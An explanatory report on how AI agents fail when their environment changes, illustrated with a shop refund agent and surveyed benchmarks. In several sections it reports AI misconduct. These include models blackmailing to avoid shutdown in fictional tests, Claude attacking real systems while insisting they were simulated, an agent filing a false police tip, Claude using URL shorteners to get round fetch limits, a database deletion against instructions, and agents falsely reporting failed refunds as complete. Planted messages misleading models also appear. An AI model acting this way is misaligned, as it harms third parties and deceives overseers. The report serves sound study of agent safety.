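# Robustness of AI agents in unknown environments, and what it means for certifying them before release

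## What is an unknown environment, and what does robustness mean there?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human oversight. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads and produces text. The surrounding software turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query, a payment or an email. An agent's environment is everything it observes or acts on: tools, data, websites, permissions, people and sometimes other agents.

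Robustness is an agent's ability to keep behaving acceptably when conditions differ from those in training and testing. Such differences are common. Software suppliers change their interfaces, shops rewrite their policies, and customers send messages that no tester imagined. This matters to anyone who must approve an agent before release, because the approval rests on tests in conditions chosen in advance.

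### The agent loop

An AI agent might handle refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent reads the message, decides it needs the order record, and calls a tool to fetch it. The record shows the price and delivery date. The agent checks the date against the shop's returns policy, asks the customer to confirm, calls the refund tool, reads the tool's reply, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The agent repeats this loop of observing, deciding and acting until it reaches its goal or something stops it.

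*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of an agent on this loop and adds the condition that people check the work much less often than the agent acts. A person can usually catch and correct a false statement from a chatbot. An agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into a transaction that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

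An agent's configuration is its model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and a change to any of these can change its behaviour. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 24 everyday, business and technical tasks, treats the configuration as the thing under test and would count even two compressed versions of one model as two configurations. Responsibility for the configuration is usually split between the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, here the shop, which puts it to use and chooses its tools and permissions. The provider may never see the environment where its agent is used.

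### The environment in formal terms

Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The name is forbidding but the parts are simple. The *state* is the full set of facts at a given moment, including facts hidden from the agent. An *action* is something the agent can do. An *observation* is what comes back to it. The *transition rule* takes the present state *s* and an action *a* and yields a new state *s′* and an observation *o*, sometimes with an element of chance:

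(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*)

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop on this pattern, with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the state as having two parts, the contents of the database and the customer's identity, wishes and progress through the conversation. The agent sees neither part directly. It can call fifteen tools, seven of which change the database, and each call returns a record or an error. It can also message the customer, who then replies. Fixed code controls how the database responds, but a language model plays the customer and may answer the same message differently each time. *CXBench* (2026), a later benchmark for regulated customer service, likewise includes customer replies in the transition rule, which makes the customer part of the environment along with the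 database.

The transition rule enforces only part of the shop's written policy. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, the software returns an error. Other rules exist only as text, and nothing stops the agent from breaking them. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still receive a full score.

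An agent chooses its actions based on the history of what it has observed, but two different states of the environment can produce the same history. Zhu and colleagues built a test around this, in which the first call to a refund tool returns an ambiguous status such as "pending". The refund has gone through in one version of the task but not in the other, and the agent sees the same text in both. If the agent always retries, it will pay twice in the first version, and if it always stops, it will leave the customer unpaid in the second. It can find out whether the refund went through by looking up the refunds on the order. On twelve tasks of this design, the models completed 70 of 180 runs when the reply was clear, 67 of 180 when it was ambiguous and the operation had taken effect, and 14 of 180 when it was ambiguous and the operation had not taken effect.

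### What can differ in use

Any part of this model can change between testing and use. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, group the changes into those that affect users' requests, the available tools and the observations the agent gets back, plus changes of domain, which affect all three at once. For a refund agent, the shop's rules, the agent's permissions and the other parties involved deserve separate attention.

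The clearest way an environment can be unknown is that its inputs differ from the ones the developer tested. The developer may have tested the agent on messages that name one order and ask for one refund, while a real customer sends two paragraphs about a ruined wedding, mentions three orders and ends with "can you sort it?"

Changes in a tool's behaviour are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. Suppose the payment company keeps a field called "amount" but starts to read it in pence instead of pounds. The agent enters 40 for a £40 refund, the tool accepts it without an error, and the customer receives 40p. Lv and colleagues distinguish this kind of change from one where the name changes but the function stays the same. A renamed field will often produce an error that somebody notices.

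The rules of the domain can change while the tools stay the same. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 45, an agent using the old policy will wrongly turn away a customer on day 38. Permissions can also change. Suppose the agent could refund any amount during testing, but the shop limits it to £100 after launch. The tool now rejects larger refunds, and the acceptable response is for the agent to say it can't issue the refund and pass the case to a person.

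The environment also includes customers and other agents, whose behavior can change. Customers may begin to use their own agents, which reword a refused claim and resubmit it every few seconds. The shop may also run a second agent that screens for fraud and, after an update, starts to hold payments that the refund agent reports as complete. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a shift between agents, in which one agent's adaptation changes the effective environment of another.

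Sometimes nearly everything in the environment is new. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent trained only on Delta's booking site that then has to use Frontier's, where pricing, seat selection and payment work differently. A refund agent is in much the same position when its provider develops it for one shop and then sells it to another.

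The timing of a shift also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, separates shifts already in place when a task begins from shifts that arise while it runs, such as an object that moves partway through. If the shop changes its return window overnight, an agent that rereads the policy at the start of every case will cope, but it will miss a change made between reading the policy and issuing the refund.

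### Distribution shift, from classifiers to agents

The general name for this is distribution shift, a difference between the situations on which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written before language-model agents existed, Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They imagined a cleaning robot that used harsh materials in an office because they had worked on factory floors, or that tried to wash a pet with soap because it had never seen one. They wanted a system that would often perform well on unfamiliar data and would recognise when it was performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

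A speech recogniser or an image classifier handles each input separately, so misreading one input does not affect the next. An agent that misreads an observation keeps the error in its history and bases every later decision on that history, which is why Lv and colleagues speak of cascading shifts. If the refund agent misreads a delivery date, it refuses the refund and closes the ticket. When the customer writes again, the agent finds a closed ticket that appears to confirm the refusal.

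For an agent, distribution shift also covers two different kinds of change. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) separates changes in how an environment works from changes in which situations arise. In January, the shop gets more returns of unwanted gifts, but its tools and rules stay the same. A new payment interface changes the transition rule, even if the customers are the same as before. More records of old conversations may well prepare an agent for the extra returns, but they will do little to prepare it for the new interface.

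The distinction between foreseen and unforeseen conditions also matters for certification. Some rare conditions are foreseen. Developers know that payment services go down, for example, and they can estimate how often and simulate an outage. An unforeseen condition is a feature of the environment that the developer did not train for, test, or rule out. Suppose the shop's warehouse starts to mark returned parcels as "delivered", meaning delivered back to the warehouse. No tool fails and no error appears, but the agent takes the word to mean delivered to the customer and refuses a refund for goods that the shop already has.

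*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the stop sign to show how quickly such lists grow. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden, displayed on an LED panel, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Once an engineer has written a case down, a test can include it as a rare event. It is much harder to know when the list is complete. A developer may be able to estimate from records of past use how often surprises occur overall, but cannot estimate how often a particular condition will occur if nobody has named it.

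Researchers disagree about what makes an environment novel. Some define novelty by what a given agent has experienced. Molineaux and colleagues define it by the difference between two environments, because otherwise nobody could compare agents with different histories on the same change. For approval before release, what matters seems to be what the developer doesn't know. A language model may have read about a condition that its developer never considered, and may handle it well, but the developer has no evidence that it will. For this purpose, an unknown environment is one that contains conditions the developer did not foresee.

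### Robustness and its neighbours

Capability is how much an agent can do when conditions are good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to environmental change separately, as the success rate in the altered environment divided by the success rate in the original one, capped at 1. If a refund agent resolves 90% of cases normally and 60% after the payment company reorders its data fields, it scores 0.67. A weaker agent that falls from 50% to 48% scores 0.96. The weaker agent is more robust, but a shop could reasonably prefer the stronger one because it resolves more cases in both environments. Success rates also count a task as incomplete when an agent hands a puzzling case to a person, even though that may have been the right thing to do.

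Reliability is broader than robustness. An agent that grants a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday is unreliable, even though nothing around it has changed. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency across repeated runs, predictability (the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures get). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, instead ties reliability to performance "under given conditions" and robustness to performance "under a variety of circumstances", including uses nobody initially anticipated. Treating robustness as part of reliability has a practical advantage, because good performance in familiar conditions is then not enough to call an agent reliable.

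Security concerns attackers, who choose conditions because they do damage. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out and study natural variation and accidental faults. Hendrycks and colleagues include both attacks and unusual events under robustness, and suggest that preparing a system for worst-case attacks may also help it handle unusual events. An attack and an accident can look the same to an agent. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) planted chat messages saying that a solved support ticket had been reopened, then asked 19 models for the ticket's status. In 47 of 57 runs, the model gave the planted status. A colleague could have posted the same messages in the same channels by honest mistake.

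Robustness is also different from having the right goal. Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective from those in which the objective is right but the training data are inadequate. A refund agent rewarded for short conversations may approve every claim, even in familiar conditions, because its objective is wrong. The distinction is less clear in what Syed and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation, where an agent pursues a substitute goal that agreed with the intended one in training but diverges from it in use. If almost every claim in training was honest, an agent that learned to please customers and one that learned to apply the policy will behave alike until dishonest claims arrive.

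A single incident can involve several of these at once. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that the company has already approved a 20% credit. The agent believes the comment, tries to issue the credit, is refused because it lacks permission, and tells the customer that the credit is on the account. It believed a false record, which is a security problem. It also handled an untested permission badly, which is a robustness problem, and then misreported its own action. Sadon and colleagues tested for these failures in separate tasks. In 2,304 answered runs, they found 266 in which the model followed planted text and 290 with false claims, typically that a refused change had gone through. A filter against planted text would not prevent the false claims. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions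 that forbade it. The assistant's configuration had also given it access to live data.

### Certification before release

Certification is a formal finding, made before release, that a system meets stated requirements. A definition in NIST's glossary describes formal testing against specified requirements, normally by a reviewer who did not build the system. NIST's *Conformity Assessment* entry defines the wider activity as a demonstration that "specified requirements are fulfilled".

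The word "specified" causes the difficulty, because an assessor certifies a system for conditions that someone has described. The stated conditions in which a system is approved to work are usually called its operating envelope. For the refund agent, they might include one payment company, orders under £200, customers who write in English and the returns policy as of a given date. The warehouse's new use of "delivered" violates none of these conditions, but no test covered it.

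Testers can miss even conditions that are written down. In one trial from *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a retail service agent passed all ten of its builder's checks, then failed about two-fifths of a separate set of tests, on branches of the policy that the checks never reached. A more careful builder could have found those branches by reading the policy, but the warehouse's change of wording appears in no policy.

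## Why do agents fail in conditions nobody foresaw?

A developer cannot write a test for a change of wording that nobody expects. But a clerk who saw a parcel in the warehouse recorded as "delivered" would probably ask somebody about it, and an agent could do the same. Many agents carry on instead, for reasons that lie in their training, in the nature of long tasks, and in the instructions and other agents that a deployer gives them.

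### Training that fits only the training conditions

Training rewards an agent's behaviour regardless of the goal behind it. An agent can therefore learn a substitute goal that happens to fit in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. This can stay hidden until the agent meets a new situation where the substitute and intended goals lead to different actions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration of such a failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent by trial and error on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through levels generated by a program, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward as trying to reach the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still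 cleared the pits and dodged the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In CoinRun, an agent that had lost its skills would have fallen into a pit, and anyone watching would have noticed. A refund agent with the CoinRun fault would still fetch records, cite the policy and write polite messages while pursuing the wrong aim.

The fix in CoinRun was simple. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. But they already knew to vary the coin's position. A refund agent trained with simulated customers who only ever wrote "yes" to confirm a refund may learn to treat any "yes" as consent. A real customer who writes "yes, the blue one, but I'd rather swap it" would then get a refund instead of an exchange. A few varied conversations in training would probably prevent this, but someone would have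 to think of the problem first.

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, can have the same weakness. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 language models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional workplace dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but the researchers concluded that it did not adequately cover agents' situations, and that in those situations the models fell back on patterns from the text they had first learned from, including science fiction about AI that goes wrong. One sign of this was that the models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

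Researchers first trained a model on scenarios built like the test. About 10,000 examples of the assistant declining to do harm cut the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of these cut it to about 1%. Yet training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A developer who relied on the original test would have thought the problem was almost solved, even though most of it remained in other situations.

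Training on different material worked better. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools or acting itself. Three million tokens of this data (a token is a word or part of one) improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. Even superficial changes to the training conversations, such as adding more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were never needed, made the model improve faster on the dilemmas.

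Alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, and training that includes reasons seems to carry over better than training on examples of correct behaviour alone. How far this goes is uncertain, because Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on smaller, older models and say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful general judgement on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement draws on the team's experience, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report controlled comparisons. The two are compatible, since a developer can find training that carries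 over and still need to check each time whether it did.

### Errors that change what comes next

Even an agent with the right aim makes mistakes, and it has more opportunities to make them in a long task. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* steps in a row without an error is *pⁿ*. For a 50-step task, that chance is about 61% if *p* is 99%, and about 22% if *p* is 97%.

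| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |

When an agent's success rate on each step falls from 99% to 97%, the share of 50-step tasks it fails doubles, from 39% to 78%. This is one reason a modest change in the environment, such as a slightly different page layout, can make an agent fail long tasks much more often, even though the drop may look minor to a tester who measures single steps.

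The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs an error. Agents often do, for instance when a tool rejects a badly formed request and the agent tries again. If the agent corrected half of its errors, its success rate over 50 steps would rise from 61% to 78% in the first case and from 22% to 47% in the second. But an agent needs some sign that an error has happened before it can repair it, and in unforeseen conditions there is often no such sign.

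The calculation also assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of error at the next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed what can happen without that assumption when a learner is trained to copy an expert. In the situations the expert visits, the learner makes a mistake with probability *ε* per step. If the learner's earlier actions had no effect on the situations it faced, it would make *εT* mistakes on average over *T* steps. But its actions determine what it sees next. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step.

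The size of the effect follows from adding up the possibilities. The learner makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability at most *ε*, and that mistake can spoil the *T* − *t* + 1 steps from there to the end. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell state the bound in the simpler and looser form *T*²*ε*. With *ε* at 1% and 50 steps, independent errors would give half a mistake on average, and the sum above allows up to 12.75.

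The formula describes a worst case for agents that learn by imitation. Current agents also learn by trial and error, so it does not predict their error rates. The mechanism still applies to them, as it did to the refund agent that took its own closed ticket as confirmation of a misread date. Even careful checking may not catch the mistake. If a customer has bought two kettles and the agent opens the wrong order, the delivery date, price and returns window will all agree because they come from the same wrong record. Syed and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a model invents a fact, makes an incorrect tool call based on it, and then uses the result in later steps. Their survey does not measure how often this happens.

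Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner on the situations its own behaviour leads to, with the expert showing what to do there. A shop can do the same by training its agent on cases where the agent opened the wrong order. This method helps only with situations that arise during training, so the agent could learn to recover from that mistake and still have no practice with a record whose words have changed meaning.

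### Judgements that outlast the evidence

An agent acts on its view of its situation, and in an unfamiliar environment that view is often wrong. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misreading an environment's labels from mispredicting what an action will do. On a new travel site, an agent may try to click "Search" when the button is called "Go". Or it may find the button and expect a list of flights, but the site opens a window asking it to confirm the date, so the rest of its plan refers to a page that isn't there.

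Their remedy for wrong predictions was to let the agent explore before it received any task. A language model invented users and things for them to try, such as a newcomer searching for a flight without choosing a date. An agent acted these out and recorded what each action did. Another model removed obvious and repeated entries, and the remaining rules were added to the agent's instructions. On 48 tasks that each involved several websites, the success rate of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rose from 2% to 23%. Not knowing how the sites behaved was therefore a large part of why the agent failed, but more than three quarters of the tasks still failed. The rules also describe each site as it was when the agent explored it, so some would become false if, for example, a shop later changed its refund form.

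A wrong initial assumption does more harm when an agent keeps it despite contrary evidence. Anthropic examined such a case in a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models, wrongly told that they had no internet access, attacked real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. To test whether the model could interpret that evidence correctly, the researchers showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the long run, with its premise and unfinished task, made it less likely to do so.

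The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the exercise network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional target. The model almost never checked this assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

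It is hard to say how much of this was honest misjudgement. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew that account because it relied on the models' own written statements about their beliefs. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The distinction matters in practice. Opus 4.7 responded to better information about authorisation, so clearer signals in the environment might have prevented much of the harm. Mythos 5 hardly responded to anything short of proof, and a developer can't count on an unfamiliar environment to supply it.

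A refund agent could go wrong in the same way without any attack. The shop's engineers might forget to rename a tool, leaving the live payment service labelled "sandbox", the usual word for a safe test environment. The agent might then conclude that no real money is involved and try several refunds to see which format works. If a customer writes that three payments have arrived and the agent doesn't reconsider its conclusion, it will treat the message as part of the test too.

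### Prohibitions with something missing

Developers and deployers often try to contain such behaviour with a written list of things the agent must not do, but the list includes only what someone thought of. If an agent could complete its task by taking a harmful action that is not on the list, the list gives it no reason to stop.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one such case, from July 18, 2026. Anthropic had an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty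 and submitted the form.

Anthropic's instructions barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but the company said they "did not rule out form submissions". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the agent's tip as spam and that no investigator received it. Anthropic did not discover the submission until September 28, more than two months later, so for most of the summer the only working safeguard was a spam filter that had not been built for this purpose.

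Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic thinks the agent was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. If that is right, the agent did roughly what the task asked. The task required a plausible entry for a form, and on this form that meant giving the police false information.

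The missing rule is hard to write, even though it looks obvious in hindsight. "Never submit a form" would also stop the agent from using a search box, which is technically a form. "Never submit a form with false information" would rule out many harmless example tasks. The existing ban on anything "destructive" arguably already covered a false homicide tip, but the agent did not apply it that way. A broad word makes it unnecessary to list every case, but the model then has to judge what the word covers, and its judgement in unfamiliar cases depends on how well its training carries over.

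A deployer can instead list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. If the list omits a useful action, the agent can't take it, but that is usually less serious than causing harm. This approach suits a refund agent, which takes only a few kinds of action on known records. It is nearly impossible for an agent that works on arbitrary web pages, because nobody can say in advance which actions the pages will offer. Even a short list can permit a harmful combination of actions. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to £100 and vouchers of up to £50, and intends every claim above £100 to go to a person. The agent can still settle a £150 complaint itself by giving both.

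In other cases the restriction existed and the agent found a way round it. Anthropic describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The company calls most of the behaviour in its account "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip was not persistence, because nothing stood in the agent's way, and adding a rule would probably have stopped it. When an agent is persistent, an added rule may block only one route, and the agent may then look for another.

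Clearer instructions would still help. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on certification, reports that Anthropic concluded it might have avoided some of the failures by stating in the tasks what was in and out of scope. Anthropic also conceded that Claude meets ambiguous and impossible tasks every day in ordinary use. For example, shops write refund policies less carefully than testers write tasks, and customers can write any request they like.

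### Other agents in the same environment

The causes so far can affect an agent working alone. When a deployer divides a task among several agents, each agent's behaviour may also depend on what it expects from the others. Syed and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the behaviour of interacting agents from their individual properties. The problems they expect include confusion over which agent has authority and agreement on an incorrect view.

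Social psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when each person in a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The same could happen in a team of agents. If a refund agent's instructions mention a second agent that screens for fraud, the refund agent may approve a suspicious claim, assuming the other will catch it. The screening agent may in turn assume that the refund agent has already checked the order.

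An example with invented numbers shows how adding a second agent can make things worse. Suppose a shop's refund agent works alone, checks every claim and catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. The shop then adds a fraud-screening agent that is just as good. If both check every claim and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of the fraud. But if each relies on the other and checks only a random half of the claims, each catches 45% of the fraud, and together they miss about 30%, three times the 10% that the first agent missed alone.

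The shop could reduce this risk by stating which agent must check which claims and by testing the two agents together. Good results from each agent alone are weak evidence of how the two will perform together, because an agent tested alone can't leave the checking to the other.

### What greater capability changes

Better models make fewer mistakes per step, which directly reduces compounding error. They are also likely to cope better with a button that has an unexpected name. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on unfamiliar websites, and it is well behind current models. But developers and deployers tend to use better models for longer tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete 500 steps without error about 61% of the time, the same rate as an agent that gets 99% right over 50 steps. The cybersecurity runs that Anthropic assessed each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

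The evidence on stubborn misjudgement is more mixed. Anthropic simulated the task that Mythos 5 had faced. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of how they behave on real systems. It also does not show that capability caused the improvement. Anthropic hypothesises that changes in its training environments did, and it found that more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning.

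Making an agent more capable does not by itself correct a wrong aim. A more skilful CoinRun agent would reach the wrong end of the level more reliably. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their training methods may work less well as models become more capable, though they have not yet seen this happen. One reason for concern is that developers are rapidly expanding training in practical skills, and the usual safety examples may not cover the new situations.

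When prohibitions are incomplete, greater capability could help or hurt. A better model may understand from a ban on destructive submissions that it should leave a police form alone, but it may also find more ways around a restriction. The false tip came from a small model. The named cases Bot Mutiny recounts of models working around access limits involved Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, which are much stronger, and a weaker model might have given up when it reached those limits.

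The number of failures also depends on how many unfamiliar situations an agent encounters. A refund agent that meets 1,000 unusual cases a month and mishandles 4% of them fails 40 times. If a better model halves that rate, the shop may well let it handle warranty claims, supplier disputes and cross-border returns too. If it then meets 10,000 unusual cases a month, it fails 200 times, sometimes in areas where nobody at the shop knows what a correct answer looks like.

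Those failures may also become harder to trace. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A reviewer who searches an agent's written reasoning for the wrong assumption behind a refund may find that the agent never wrote it down.

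## How much do agents lose when their environment changes?

Researchers usually measure this loss by running an agent on a set of tasks, changing its environment, and running it again. In some experiments the agent succeeds almost as often as before, and in others it succeeds less than half as often. Most of this variation seems to come from what the experimenters changed, and some from how the agent was trained.

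### Faults, renamed fields and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest measurement. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people find simple but that take an agent several steps, such as searching the web or reading a spreadsheet. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, but not its shop tasks. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept the other 26. Each model attempted every task five times.

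They then disturbed the tasks in several ways. To simulate faults, a program interfered with one in five tool calls, for example by causing a timeout or returning an error message. To simulate a changed interface, the researchers renamed fields, wrapped each reply in an extra layer and changed the format of dates and times, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each request five times the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. For example, one version of a question about Paris's population ended with "latest census pls".

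For each disturbance, they then took their capped robustness ratio, where *A* is the success rate without it and *A*′ the rate with it:

*R* = min(*A*′ / *A*, 1)

In an invented example, an airline agent succeeds in 104 of 130 undisturbed runs (26 tasks, five runs each). With reworded requests it succeeds in 91, so *R* is 91/104, or 0.875. With the changed interface it succeeds in 102, which gives 0.98. With faults it succeeds, by chance, in 107, which gives 1.03, capped at 1. The overall robustness score is the average of the three, about 0.95, even though the agent loses one in eight of its successes when customers word their requests carelessly.

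Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed interfaces, especially on the airline tasks. Rewording requests still hurt performance, by amounts that varied widely between models. Most of the strongest models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it often takes the right one even when it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, an early misreading can lead the agent to a different search, and the error compounds.

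The result for faults is less impressive than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) persist through all three retries, and about 2% of all calls end in a lasting failure. In a task with ten calls, about four in five runs would have no lasting failure.

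Nine in ten of the lasting failures are also obvious, because the agent gets a timeout, a server error or a refused connection. The rest return incomplete, garbled or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer. A refund agent that makes ten calls per case would get such data about once in 50 cases. So the test mostly shows that models cope with occasional, obvious errors.

The interface test was mild too, because the agent received new tool definitions along with the new names, and software translated its calls back before running them. An agent that passes can handle changes in how an interface is presented, but it may still miss a change in meaning, such as "amount" now being in pence. Rabanser and colleagues say their tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in use, and leave out others such as a new version of a tool's interface or a database moved to a new structure.

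### Why reliability rose less than accuracy

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues compute overall reliability as the average of robustness, consistency and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but very harmful act.

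Robustness to faults and interface changes was already near its maximum, so it can't explain much of the lag. Consistency was a bigger problem. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at one task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, as does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two refund agents with the same 80% accuracy can therefore be very different to work with. The shop can send exchanges to a person if one agent always fails on them and never on anything else, but it can't single out a type of request to send if the other agent fails one time in five on everything.

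To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In newer models, average confidence was closer to the actual success rate. On the airline tasks, however, most models' ratings could not be used to tell their successes from their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem for a shop that wants its agent to hand over doubtful cases, because the agent may sound as sure about those as about the rest.

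The most common rule violation on these tasks was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke rules much less often overall.

### Agents trained in one environment

Losses were much larger when researchers trained an agent in one fixed environment and then changed that environment. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to use tools on 6,050 simple tasks about places and calculations. One copy learned from worked examples and another by trial and error, until both succeeded almost every time in the original environment.

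Both copies coped well when a tool returned a table or a plain text log instead of the usual structured data, which agrees with what Rabanser and colleagues found in much larger models. Changes to how the tools worked lowered performance far more. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but had a new description that forbade its use. In a second, a tool replied that it was obsolete and named its replacement. In a third, the order in which two tools had to run was reversed, and the change was documented. The copy trained on examples lost about 50, 45 and 28 percentage points on these tests. The copy trained by trial and error read the descriptions more carefully and switched to the replacement tool, but it also failed badly when the order changed.

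When a tool returned a message saying it was obsolete, the copy trained on examples tended to carry on as if the call had worked, and invented the result. When a necessary tool broke and had no alternative, the copy trained by trial and error usually recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a reward designed on the assumption that every problem had a solution. A shop's agent making the same mistake would see that the payment service was down and still tell the customer that the refund had gone through.

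Before this training, the same model lost only about 30, 8.5 and 8.5 points on the three tests. Some of the difference arises because the untrained model succeeded less often and so had less to lose. But it lost about 30 points to the misleading tool name, so a low starting score doesn't fully explain why it lost only 8.5 to the obsolete tool. Training on a fixed set of tools seems to have made the model worse at detecting that a tool had changed.

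In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an agent in one environment helps or harms it in another. They trained each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by trial and error in one of five environments, then tested it in the other four. The environments were a shopping site, a search-based quiz, a simulated household, a crafting game and a small grid world.

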